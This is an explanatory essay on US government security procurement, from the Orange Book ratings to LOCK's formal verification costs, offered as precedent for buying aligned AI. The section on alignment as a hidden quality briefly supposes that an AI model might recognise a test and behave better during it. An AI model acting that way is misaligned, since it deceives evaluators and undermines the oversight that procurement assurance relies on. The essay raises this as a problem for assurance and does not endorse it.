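# Government procurement standards for software security, from the Orange Book to secure-software attestation, as precedents for buying aligned AI

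## Buying software security that the buyer cannot inspect

Government procurement standards for software security require a product to have a rating, a certificate, an authorization or a signed statement before an agency may buy or run it. The United States has set such conditions since 1983, when the Defense Department published the Orange Book, a scale for rating the security of computer systems. The rationale is that a customer as large as the government might lead vendors to build secure products that ordinary customers do not pay for. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2024) reports that contracting in fiscal year 2023 came to $456.0 billion for the Defense Department and $303.2 billion for all other agencies. The record of these attempts is also relevant to whether a government could buy AI systems on condition that they are aligned, meaning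 that they pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching.

### Why careful vendors cannot charge for care

A customer choosing between two email servers can compare their prices, speed and functions, but cannot see how many exploitable mistakes each one contains. The economist George Akerlof (1970) analysed this kind of market in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using used cars as his example. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers know only the average, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. Owners of good cars then decline to sell, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down further. In his formal version, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and no car is sold even though the would-be buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any price *p*, the cars on offer have an average quality of *p*/2, which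 is worth only 3*p*/4 to those buyers.

The car example also works with software, here with invented figures. An agency would pay up to $300 a copy for a carefully built email server and $100 for a careless one. The careful product costs its vendor $220 a copy and the careless one $80. If the agency could tell them apart, the careful vendor would earn $80 a copy and the careless vendor $20. Because it can't, it offers what an average product is worth, which is $200 if half the products are carefully built. The careful vendor would lose $20 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market or starts to cut corners. Once the agency learns that only careless products remain, its offer drops to $100.

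The problem remains even if a larger share of products is carefully built. If the share is 60%, the agency's offer rises to $220 and careful vendors break even, but a careless vendor earns $140 a copy at the same price. The problem is worse for software than for used cars, because a used car's quality is fixed by the time its owner thinks of selling, whereas a software vendor chooses how much care to take and earns more by taking less.

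A certificate that only careful products can earn would repair this market if it were cheap enough. The careful vendor could then charge $300 and earn $80 a copy, minus the cost of the certificate. Since a careless vendor still earns $20 a copy, being careful is more profitable only if the certificate costs less than $60 a copy. Most of the cost of examining a product is fixed, however, so the cost per copy depends on sales. If the examination costs $600,000, the vendor must sell more than 10,000 certified copies to come out ahead, which is a serious obstacle if only a few agencies insist on the certificate.

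Ross Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), and it became the standard account. As Anderson and Moore later summarized it, most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing for strengthening their code. Ian Grigg objects in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) that the sellers do not know either. He points out that the owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps but has no good way to check that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar would test the alarm against only that burglar, and the next one will look for whatever gap the first one missed. The alarm's maker is in much the same position. Grigg argues that buyers and sellers, both ignorant, herd towards "best practices" that protect them from blame.

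Grigg's evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledges, and he probably goes too far. A vendor does know whether it reviewed its code, how long it tested and which reported bugs it left open, but not how many flaws remain. It can therefore report its practices truthfully, but its claims about the resulting security are partly guesses.

### Features and assurance

Evaluators distinguish between security features and assurance, either of which a buyer might mean by "secure". Security features are the mechanisms that a user encounters, such as a password prompt or a log of who opened which file. Assurance is evidence that the product does what its vendor claims and nothing harmful. *Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991) illustrates the difference with two painted picnic tables. They look alike and seat the same number of people, but one is made of pressure-treated lumber and will last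 longer.

A system can have a security feature without assurance that the feature works. Some early computer systems, for example, attached passwords to files instead of to users. Anyone could see the feature, and it looked like access control, but it did not make individual users accountable for what they did. A design review by an independent team, which is a form of assurance, would probably have caught the mistake.

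Assurance is hard to measure directly. The committee judged in 1991 that the interfaces of real products were too complex to test exhaustively, and that mathematical proof could not yet extend from a written security policy to the code a machine runs. Evaluators therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as documentation, development practices and the trustworthiness of the developers. The committee compared two identical products, one built by staff with top-secret clearances in a guarded facility and delivered with extensive documentation, the other built without any of this. The first would probably get a much higher assurance rating. Such a rating measures the evaluator's confidence, which a vendor can raise with paperwork alone.

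### The market in 1991

The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter by the same committee, explains why so few secure products were on sale. Its central claim is the lemons argument, that vendors found it financially risky to build trustworthy systems because customers could not evaluate them and so would not pay for them. An endnote cites Akerlof, ten years before Anderson did. The committee added some causes that the lemons model leaves out. A vendor that released a secure product ahead of its rivals could charge extra for a year or two, after which customers expected the same protection as standard. Vendors also told the committee that customers described the security they would like but never said they would refuse a product without it.

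Federal agencies behaved little better than private customers. The committee collected 30 requests for proposals from 1989, ten from defense organizations and twenty from civil agencies. Five stated no security requirements. Thirteen required compliance with federal security standards, but three of those did not specify an Orange Book level. The Air Force dropped a security requirement for personal computers from one request because no conforming machines were available. Agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available, worked well and was compatible with their existing equipment. Vendors saw no sign that lacking a rating hurt sales, so they had little reason to seek one.

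Meanwhile, another part of the government discouraged vendors from building the most secure systems by requiring case-by-case export approval for those at the top two Orange Book levels. Major vendors often earned half their revenue or more abroad. The State Department had granted every such application in the previous three years, about 15 a year, so it was the delay and uncertainty that deterred vendors. The committee could not say how much the export rules discouraged them compared with high development costs and weak demand.

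This evidence is mostly testimony. The National Academies committee said that market data were scarce and of questionable quality, and it relied on its members' experience and interviews with vendors. Thirty requests for proposals are also a small sample. The committee's account of federal buying still matters for what came later, because vendors do not change what they build to meet a requirement that agencies waive whenever it becomes inconvenient.

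Akerlof had expected private institutions such as guarantees, brand names and licensing to develop where quality was uncertain. Guarantees and brand names did little for software. Vendors of packaged software disclaimed nearly all warranties in their licenses and typically offered to replace a faulty disk or refund the fee. Anderson observed that managers buy from big-name suppliers even when they know the product is poor, because nobody gets fired for it. The 1991 committee wanted Congress to consider moving some of the risk of bad software from users to vendors. Federal purchasers mostly asked for proof of security instead.

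### Four instruments

Proof can reach a purchaser in four ways, which differ in who does the checking.

| Instrument | What the buyer relies on | Who bears the cost | Who can detect a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by an outside body | A rating or certificate from examiners who studied the product | The vendor prepares the evidence; the government or the vendor pays the examiners | The examiners, as far as their time and the evidence reach |
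| Authorization by the buyer | An agency official's formal acceptance of the risk of running the system | The agency for the review, the vendor for the documents | The agency's assessors |
| Self-attestation by the seller | A signed statement that the vendor follows stated practices | The vendor, mostly in staff time | The vendor's employees, and investigators after something goes wrong |
| Disclosure of ingredients | A list of the components inside the product | The vendor to compile it, the buyer to make use of it | Anyone able to compare the list with the delivered software |

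How far a buyer can trust a security evaluation depends a lot on who pays the examiner. Government staff carried out Orange Book evaluations for the government's own use. Under the Common Criteria, the international standard that followed, the vendor hires a commercial laboratory, and Anderson argued that vendors would look for the one that asked the fewest questions. He had taken part in half a dozen or so disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory, though disputed cases are not a fair sample. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) lists the same complaint among the common criticisms of the scheme. It also describes the intended remedy, a third party that oversees the laboratories to keep their judgments consistent.

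Who bears the loss when a claim turns out to be false matters just as much. Anderson's example is cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones and had much less fraud, because they bore the losses and so spent the money more effectively. By that reasoning, the reliability of a signed attestation depends largely on the penalty for signing a false one. An agency official who authorizes a system has a stake in its safety but also wants it running. A list of a product's software components is easier to check than an attestation or an authorization, but it doesn't reveal mistakes in the code the vendor wrote itself.

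### How the US government buys

Several bodies share responsibility for federal buying. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, sets policy for the agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies can use, and a March 2025 executive order directed agencies to use these contracts more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies defend their networks. Vendors do not have to follow a NIST publication on software development unless a law, an OMB policy or a contract requires them to.

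The types of rule differ in whom they bind and how long they last. Only Congress can repeal a law. An OMB memorandum instructs agencies, not vendors, and a later administration can withdraw it with another memorandum. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), in effect since 1984, tells most executive agencies how to buy and which clauses to put in their contracts. The Defense Department, GSA and NASA issue it jointly, and they normally have to publish proposed changes for comment before making them final. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the contract, rather than the FAR itself, binds the vendor. A change to the FAR generally applies only to contracts that agencies award afterwards.

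An agency that does not want to wait can issue a class deviation, an approved departure from the regulation for a whole class of contracts. The current rewrite of the FAR has used most of these forms in turn. It started with an April 2025 executive order and an OMB memorandum, and model class deviations then replaced each part of the regulation for the interim (law firm Schwabe, *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*). Formal proposals followed in June and September 2026, and a last set is still to come (law firm Wiley, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026).

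### Alignment as a hidden quality

An agency that tries out an AI model can see how well it drafts, codes or answers questions, but not whether it would pursue the same aims with more authority, less supervision or in an untested situation. In the terms above, capabilities are the features and alignment is largely a matter of assurance. The lemons argument also applies here. If buyers cannot tell an aligned model from one that merely behaves well in a demonstration, a developer that spends money on alignment cannot charge more for it.

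Grigg's objection also applies to AI, and more strongly. The developer of an AI model knows how it trained and tested the model but cannot reliably tell from the result what the model's aims are, so an honest developer may sign a false statement. A good test result is weaker evidence for an AI model than for an email server, because the model might recognize the test and behave better during it. No known federal rule yet requires a general assurance of alignment, and the contract terms that agencies have adopted since 2025 are narrower.

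Three measures can be used to compare schemes as different as a 1983 rating scale and a 2025 contract clause. Cost is the money and time that vendors and the government spend per product, including the delay before an agency can use it. Uptake is the number of vendors or products that met the requirement, compared with the number that agencies bought even though they did not meet it. Market effect is the change in what vendors sell to the government and to other buyers. High uptake does not guarantee a market effect, because a vendor can make one version for agencies that insist on the requirement and another for everyone else. The 1991 committee already saw a two-tier market, with rated systems for agencies that handled classified information and lighter safeguards for other buyers, who made up most of the market.

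## The Orange Book, 1983 to 1999

### From building secure systems to rating them

The Defense Department began to worry about computer security in the 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use one machine at once. Until then, computers had run jobs in batches, and agencies that handled secrets had kept the machines in locked vaults. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command flew mostly unclassified cargo and passenger flights, but it occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to manage both on a computer that staff without security clearance also used. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the government's criteria back to requests like this one. Steven Lipner is judging events in which he took part, since he worked on the Air Force's research in the 1970s and later managed a secure operating system project at the computer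 maker Digital Equipment.

Two expert panels studied the problem. The first, under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, concluded in 1970 that the technology of the day could not protect classified data on a machine open to uncleared users, and that ordinary commercial software was unlikely to have the necessary controls. The second, led by the consultant James P. Anderson, estimated in 1972 that the lack of machines that could do this cost the Air Force $100 million a year. MacKenzie and Pottinger report in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997) that "tiger teams" trying to break into existing systems had always succeeded. Marvin Schaefer, who worked on such break-ins and later became chief scientist of the government's evaluation center, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that patched systems were easier to break into the next time, because the patches generally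 brought new flaws.

The 1972 panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data against a set of rules. It must meet three conditions. Programs must be unable to bypass it, they must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Without the third condition, nobody can know that the first two hold. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the panel, called the software that implements a reference monitor a security kernel. The approach was attractive because evaluators could concentrate on the kernel and ignore the quality of the rest of the operating system. An early demonstration kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

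The panel assumed that the government would pay for the research and then order secure machines to its own specifications, but this did not work out. Project Guardian, an attempt to rebuild Honeywell's Multics operating system around a kernel, lost its funding in 1976, partly because some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, who by then oversaw computer security policy at the Pentagon, turned to commercial products instead. *New vistas on info-system security* (Ware, 1997) describes the bargain that followed in late 1980. Industry would pay to develop secure operating systems, the government would evaluate them for free, and vendors could sell agencies any system that passed, without further qualification.

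Walker wanted to place the evaluators at a civilian body, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected the idea, and the center opened inside the NSA in 1981. Ware notes that almost nobody from civil agencies or commercial users attended the workshops that produced the criteria, although the promoters came to believe that the criteria would suit both.

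### A rule that users cannot switch off

The drafters cared most about mandatory access control. Suppose Ana, who has a Secret clearance, stores a file of Secret aircraft ranges on a computer she shares with Ben, who has no clearance. Under discretionary access control, Ana decides who may open the file, so she can share it with Ben on purpose or by mistake. Under mandatory access control, the system labels the file Secret and refuses Ben access even if Ana wants him to have it.

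This rule against "reading up" does not stop every leak. Ana might run a Trojan horse, such as a formatting program in which somebody has hidden extra instructions. The program runs with Ana's clearance, so it can copy her Secret file into an unclassified file that Ben can open. Ben can then read the secret, though neither of them has opened a file above their clearance. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, added a second rule against "writing down". While a program has a Secret file open for reading, it can write only to files labelled Secret or higher, so the Trojan horse cannot copy the file anywhere Ben can read it.

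Data can still leak under both rules. The Trojan horse may open an unclassified file for reading, and the system stops other programs from changing the file while it is open. The Trojan horse can therefore send the secret one bit at a time by opening and closing the file. A program run by Ben tries to write to the file once a second, and records a one when the system refuses and a zero when it doesn't. Designers call this a covert channel. They could make such channels slower, but removing all of them was infeasible, and trying to do so often slowed the machine for its legitimate users.

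The rules also got in the way of ordinary work. While Ana has her Secret file open, she cannot save an unclassified note to Ben. A program that prints documents of every classification has to break the second rule. Designers exempted such "trusted" programs, and evaluators then had to check each of them too. Schaefer saw similar trouble in the Pentagon during the Vietnam War with ADEPT-50, an early secure system. ADEPT-50 gave each new file the highest label of anything its author had opened in the session and the narrowest list of permitted readers, so colleagues were soon locked out. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which a military message system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules proved almost unusable.

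### What each class added

The center published its criteria in August 1983, in the orange cover that gave them their nickname. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*, the Defense Department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985, and a directive required their use throughout the department.

Some of the experts had wanted vendors to choose features and assurance separately. Schell argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare security designs, so they needed a single scale. He won, and the drafters modelled the labels on bond ratings. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains that a buyer was supposed to set the minimum class using a risk index, which measures the gap between the clearance of the least trusted user and the classification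 of the most sensitive data.

Each class included the requirements of the class below it. The table shows what each class added, the system named as a likely candidate in the first public draft or its presentation in May 1982, and the number of evaluations Lipner counts.

| Class | What it added | Candidate in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that failed evaluation | None | None counted |
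| C1 | Separation of users, who can protect their own files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability through logins and an audit log; finer control over sharing | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control over a defined part of the system | Honeywell's GCOS with added controls | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory control over the whole system, a formal model of the security policy, analysis of covert channels | Multics | 6 |
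| B3 | A full reference monitor without inessential code | Multics as Project Guardian would have rebuilt it | 5 |
| A1 | No new features; mathematical verification of the design | SCOMP, Honeywell's secure minicomputer, and other kernel projects | 4 |

Class A1 adds only assurance, and its proofs cover a system's design but not its code. The drafters first included a class A2, in which vendors would also verify the code, but dropped it as beyond the state of the art. On one early project, highly trained specialists had managed two to six verified lines of code per working day, and by one estimate fewer than 200 such people existed.

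Experts disagreed about whether proving the design alone was worthwhile. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built a leading theorem prover, called it nonsense to trust a proven design before anyone had shown that the running program implements it. Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute, thought proving the design was a sensible place to start. He argued that a proof of the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that by the time an evaluation is complete, the vendor has moved on by three or four versions.

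### How an evaluation went

A vendor submitted its product with manuals, test records and a brief account of the design. A team drawn from government and research contractors examined them. If the product passed, the center added it to an Evaluated Products List. Vendors could cite the list in their advertising, and procurement officers could cite it in their specifications.

The 1982 draft had used RACF, IBM's add-on for controlling access to files on its mainframes, as an example of C2. In 1984, in one of the first results, RACF unexpectedly received C1, a rating no other product ever got. Lipner recalls that discussion at the time centered on object reuse, the requirement that a new file not contain data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought enforcing it would slow the system too much. The competing product ACF2 did enforce it and earned a C2 at about the same time.

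Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, gives a different reason. He says IBM let customers turn off the audit log to gain speed, but C2 required auditing. Lipner found no document that settles the question, and both men may be right. In either account, IBM had put speed ahead of a security requirement. IBM continued with evaluation, and the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report IBM MVS/ESA* (1990) covers a later version of the operating system that RACF protected.

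Other disputes arose from the wording. The criteria used terms such as "named objects" and "storage objects", which the drafters thought they all understood the same way. Schaefer writes that when evaluators asked what a passage meant, the drafters often disagreed with one another. The disputed questions included whether a message channel between two programs counted as an object that needed access control, and whether an operator with physical access to the machine and its printouts had to log in like everyone else. In 1985 the center opened an online forum for such questions, which had more than 2,500 entries by 2000. One from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

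Unusual designs fared badly in evaluations. One vendor controlled file access by a method the evaluators found hard to follow, and they made the vendor build a tool that reported each user's rights in a form they could accept. The National Research Council committee objected in 1991 that vendors got no credit for protection that exceeded the criteria or served the same purpose in another way.

Documentation also caused friction. At C2 and B1, the criteria required little more than a statement of the product's approach to protection and a description of how its parts fit together. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were insisting on extensive design documents because they could not understand the products without them. Commercial vendors rarely had complete or current ones, so they hired people to write them. The documents satisfied the evaluators, but the developers did not work from them. Ware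 remarks that nobody had foreseen this cost to vendors at the time of the 1980 bargain.

Evaluators treated their interpretations of the criteria as case law. A ruling could take from weeks to years, and it tended to add a requirement rather than clarify an existing one, which participants called "criteria creep". Vendors had to make design decisions in the meantime, often without advice, because evaluators could not commit themselves before a ruling. Schaefer recalls vendors abandoning projects because the hardware had become obsolete during evaluation. BLACKER, a set of devices for securing a military network, got its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Even when a vendor succeeded, the rated version was often several releases older than the one on sale. The center eventually created a program to extend ratings to new releases, starting with the lower classes.

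Schaefer admits that the center knew of flaws in the criteria soon after publication. Its managers refused to revise the text because they feared that new arguments would delay its adoption as a Defense Department standard.

### "C2 by '92"

The center had expected vendors to enter the scale at C2 and move up quickly. Its staff referred to B1 as mandatory access control with training wheels and thought the important work would happen at B2 and above. But of the 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998 in Lipner's table, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. The number of products was smaller, because vendors submitted successive versions of some of them.

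By the end of 1990 the center had completed 20 evaluations, three of them at B2 or above. Another twelve at B2 or above followed, but Lipner found no new projects that sought those ratings. Several of the twelve were for versions of SCOMP and of Secure Xenix, a system that IBM had built but gave to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

The center had already set a more modest goal. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the center promoted this under the slogan "C2 by '92". The aim was to fill the products list by creating demand at the lower end of the scale. Judging by Lipner's figures, this seems to have worked, though rather late. The center completed 30 evaluations by the end of 1992 and 46 in the next six years, 28 of them in 1994 and 1995. Despite the push for C2, B1 evaluations grew faster than C2 evaluations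 after 1990, although repeat evaluations exaggerate the trend.

The policy succeeded with almost no effort from agencies because most vendors sought a C2 rating for the operating system they sold to everybody. An official who had never heard of the policy would usually get an evaluated operating system just by buying a commercial one. This avoided the weakness that the 1991 committee had found in federal buying, because nobody had to turn down an attractive product for the sake of security. It was possible only because C2 required features that vendors were willing to put in their ordinary products.

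An official's computer might not match the configuration that had been rated. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that in the summer of 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to stand-alone computers with their floppy drives disabled.

Requirements above C2 caused trouble for buyers. When Multics was the only B2 product on the list, a procurement officer would not let the Air Force require B2 because he considered the requirement anticompetitive. Other agencies asked for A1 systems when B1 would have been enough, since all their users were cleared for nearly everything on the machine. At least one demanded A2, which was not in the published criteria. Schaefer and his colleagues could not even persuade the center's own director and most of its office chiefs to use a product from the list.

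### Two evaluations for one product

The center accepted only American vendors, so other governments set up their own schemes. Canada issued criteria in 1989. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands published joint criteria in 1991, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). A company that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations, one with the center and one in a European country.

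The Europeans also gave up the single scale. The Orange Book tied assurance to features, so a simple product built with great care had no suitable class. Only systems with labels and mandatory controls could be rated as high assurance, and these tended to be large. SCOMP had about 20,000 lines of security-critical code, far more than the small kernel of the early demonstrations, and European observers thought this size was partly why proofs were so difficult. ITSEC therefore graded features and assurance separately. Schaefer never accepted the change. He predicted that even sophisticated buyers would struggle to compare products once every vendor could choose its own combination of features and assurance.

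Talks about a common scheme began in the early 1990s. In 1999 the participating governments signed up to the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC.

### Was the government too small a customer?

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. In his view, the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes the criteria required. He also thinks researchers and vendors largely wasted the effort they spent on mandatory controls, formal models and excessive documentation.

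The best case against Lipner rests on the C2 rating, which required personal logins, control over who can open a file and audit logs. All three are now normal in commercial operating systems. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, argues that Windows NT needed stronger security to meet "C2 by '92", and that today's Windows descends from it. Lipner accepts that most major vendors sought C2 ratings and that the features are common, but he calls it an open question whether the features would have appeared anyway. Some probably would have, since RACF, ACF2 and a third add-on were on sale before the Orange Book came out, and mainframe customers were already paying for access control.

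Object reuse is better evidence, because IBM's engineers thought it too slow and few users would notice its absence. Faigin lists it among the features that spread with "C2 by '92". This is one person's recollection, without a count of products before and after, but it is the most plausible example of a change that the market would not have produced on its own.

Assurance did not spread in the same way. Faigin observes that careful design analysis never became commercial practice and that vendors wrote their design documents after the fact, which added nothing to assurance. He explains that "people don't pay for invisible assurance". Two decades after the first criteria, Schaefer complained that Microsoft's C2 systems needed regular security patches and that essentially no commercial system in use matched the protection of Multics.

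Several participants think the main benefit was the spread of knowledge. An unnamed participant, commenting on Faigin's essay, calls the evaluations essentially a failure but says they brought security expertise from government research into the companies that made most products. Engineers then took that expertise with them when they changed jobs, according to the same comment. Ware similarly credits the assurance requirements with encouraging better software engineering. These effects are plausible but hard to verify, and the people who report them spent years on the effort.

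Nobody seriously disputes that the policy failed for the upper rating classes. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it later reworked the system, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5 percent over B3, and the company stopped its work on formal proofs. In 1990, Digital cancelled a system intended for A1 because it expected too few buyers.

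The government's small share of the computer market is less clearly to blame. By the mid-1990s the Defense Department had more than two million computers. If it had insisted on a high rating for just 1 percent of them, vendors could have sold 20,000 machines. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Highly rated systems were expensive and came to market late, so agencies waived their requirements and bought newer, cheaper products, and low sales kept the prices of secure systems high. Schaefer puts more of the blame on his own center, whose slow and unpredictable evaluations drove vendors away. The government could not control its share of the market, but it could have corrected both of these problems by enforcing its requirements and speeding up its evaluations.

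## What the highest Orange Book rating cost two developers

Stricter enforcement and faster evaluations would not have removed the cost of building an A1 system, whose design the vendor had to verify mathematically. Detailed figures exist for one attempt, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK). The government's evaluation center started the project to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and spun off the team as Secure Computing Corporation in 1989. Contract rules required both companies to log labor hours by task, and Pentagon auditors reviewed the logs. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith 2001) combines the logs for 1987 to 1992 with counts of code and flaws. Smith had worked on LOCK and was still at Secure Computing when he published the paper.

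### Verifying LOCK's design

LOCK was a computer for many users at terminals, with a second processor for security decisions. When a program tried to open a file, the main machine sent a request to the second processor, which checked it against the access rules. The authoritative copy of those rules was kept on the second processor, where a malicious program on the main machine would find it harder to alter. Users worked in a version of Unix that ran outside the security-critical software and could not override it, so the developers did not have to verify Unix. The security-critical part still had 115,887 lines of code, nearly six times as many as SCOMP.

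LOCK reached about 97 percent of the speed of a comparable Unix machine on a commercial benchmark, despite the reputation of secure systems for being slow. The government had asked for at least 80 percent.

To verify the design, mathematicians first wrote the security policy in a formal language called Gypsy. The policy was noninterference, under which nothing a Secret program does may affect what an unclassified program can observe. This is broader than the rules against reading up and writing down, because it also covers covert channels. The mathematicians then described in Gypsy how the security-critical software should behave, and used a theorem prover to show that this design obeyed the policy. Finally, they compared the design with the code, but finished this only for the data structures and two of the software's services.

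About 61 percent of the Gypsy text consisted of lemmas, intermediate results that the mathematicians wrote only so that the prover could finish. One mathematician ran three proofs at once on three computers. Some people questioned whether the prover's reasoning was sound, and its proofs were too long to check by hand. The team had more success with proofs written for other mathematicians. These better explained why the system was secure, though a human reader might miss an error that a machine would catch.

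### Hours and dollars

The program cost about $23 million between 1987 and 1992. The table divides 211,391 hours of labor into ordinary development and the extra tasks that high assurance required. It leaves out program management and hardware.

| Activity | Ordinary hours | Extra hours for high assurance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 | 0 | 0% |
| Security-critical software | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
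| Unix software | 18,250 | 0 | 0% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

The 58 percent is 37,581 divided by 64,448, and the 26 percent is 44,163 divided by 167,228. The 58 percent figure probably overstates the relative cost of formal assurance, because it excludes the system engineering and testing that the security-critical software also needed.

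With management and hardware, the total rises to 245,041 hours. If an hour of assurance work cost as much as the average hour, the extra tasks accounted for about $4 million of the $23 million. A large vendor could have recovered that from a popular product. Over fewer than 30 machines, as with SCOMP, the same $4 million comes to more than $130,000 per machine.

LOCK never completed its evaluation, so this spending did not earn it a rating. Government reviewers had already seen the documents that A1 required, but the evaluators might still have demanded expensive revisions. Secure Computing was new and struggling and could not afford that risk. In *TCSEC*, a conference talk, Smith (2013) adds that the company had expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation because LOCK was the agency's own project. When the time came, the NSA was not prepared to pay.

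### What formal methods found

The developers also recorded how they discovered flaws in LOCK's multilevel security, the mechanisms that keep classified data from users without the necessary clearance.

| Activity | Share of these flaws found | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing system specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Writing the formal policy and design | 25% | 27% |
| Comparing the design with the code | 18% | 12% |
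| Proving that the design obeys the policy | 25% | 8% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 11% | 34% |

The three formal activities (the second to fourth rows) found 68 percent of the flaws in 47 percent of the hours. The proofs took especially few hours per flaw, but the team could not have attempted them without the formal policy and design, which took another 27 percent of the hours.

The 68 percent figure probably overstates how much formal methods contributed. LOCK began as research, and its managers gave formal work priority over testing when money was short. The team never systematically tested access between all the security levels. When the developers later ran such tests on LOCK's successor, they found many flaws in its multilevel security. Thorough testing might also have caught some of the flaws that formal methods found, but no one knows how many.

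The successor was the Standard Mail Guard, a machine that passes email between a Secret network and an unclassified one. By 1991 offices were replacing terminals with networked personal computers, and LOCK, which had neither graphics nor networking, had become "a solution looking for a problem". Military organizations kept a separate network for each classification level and often carried disks between them. Secure Computing added networking to LOCK and spent about $9 million over two years turning it into a mail guard. Roughly half the development work went into making LOCK faster and more reliable.

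During one 90-day period, the guard's developers, testers and assurance team found about 205 flaws of every kind. Only 24 of them, or 12 percent, concerned multilevel security, the kind of flaw that formal methods could detect. (The paper's abstract gives 14 percent.) The assurance team found 39 of the 205, or 19 percent, some of them by chance.

These figures are compatible with the 68 percent, which was a share of the multilevel security flaws in LOCK. Such flaws made up 12 percent of the mail guard's 205 flaws. Formal specification and proof found about half of the guard's multilevel security flaws, much as they had in LOCK, but that was only about a dozen of the 205. The other flaws could include a crash or lost mail, which the policy did not forbid.

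Counting flaws undervalues formal methods in one respect, because it gives a crash the same weight as a leak of secret mail. Defense officials called multilevel computers "felony boxes" because of the legal penalties for setting up a system that leaked. A buyer facing those penalties might reasonably pay a lot to find a dozen possible leaks, but also needs a machine that stays up. Smith reports that the formally verified LOCK was too unreliable for serious use, while the thoroughly tested mail guard went into service around the world.

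The mail guard also exposed a more serious problem with proof. It was meant to let users on the Secret network send mail to the unclassified network after checking that a message contained nothing secret. LOCK's policy prohibited this, so the guard software had to bypass it. The proof then established that the machine enforced multilevel security except where privileged software bypassed it, and the early policy left that software to some other, unspecified check. The proof was correct but no longer covered the part of the machine most likely to leak. In later releases the developers extended the policy to describe how the guard was supposed to work, which made the proofs relevant again.

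A buyer who pays for a proof therefore needs to know what it leaves out. Smith concludes that formal assurance is worth its cost only if the formal requirements cover enough of what is critical in the system. He also notes that formal assurance teams were hard to staff, which the logs do not capture. Any high-technology region has experienced testers, but productive members of a formal assurance team usually needed a graduate degree, and people who could lead such a team were very rare.

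Roger Schell, who originated the security kernel, rejected the LOCK figures. He told Smith they were completely different from what he had seen on other A1 projects, notably BLACKER, and concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith disagrees and points out that Schell had no documentation to support this. Both men had an interest in the matter. In 2012 Schell was president of Aesec, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview* (2012), and Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* lists the A1 system GEMSOS as an Aesec product. Audited logs deserve more weight than a recollection, but these logs come from a single project that started as research, so the 58 percent may not hold for other projects.

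### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment found a way to offer high assurance while letting customers keep their existing software. Its VAX security kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine could run VMS or ULTRIX-32, the standard operating systems for Digital's VAX computers, with their usual applications. The kernel isolated the virtual machines from one another and controlled what data they could share. Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* how Digital designed the hardware, the microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor) and the software to meet A1.

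An agency could therefore keep Secret work in one virtual machine and unclassified work in another without buying new applications. The VAX kernel supported familiar programming interfaces. Smith observes that A1 systems tended not to, which made them hard to sell.

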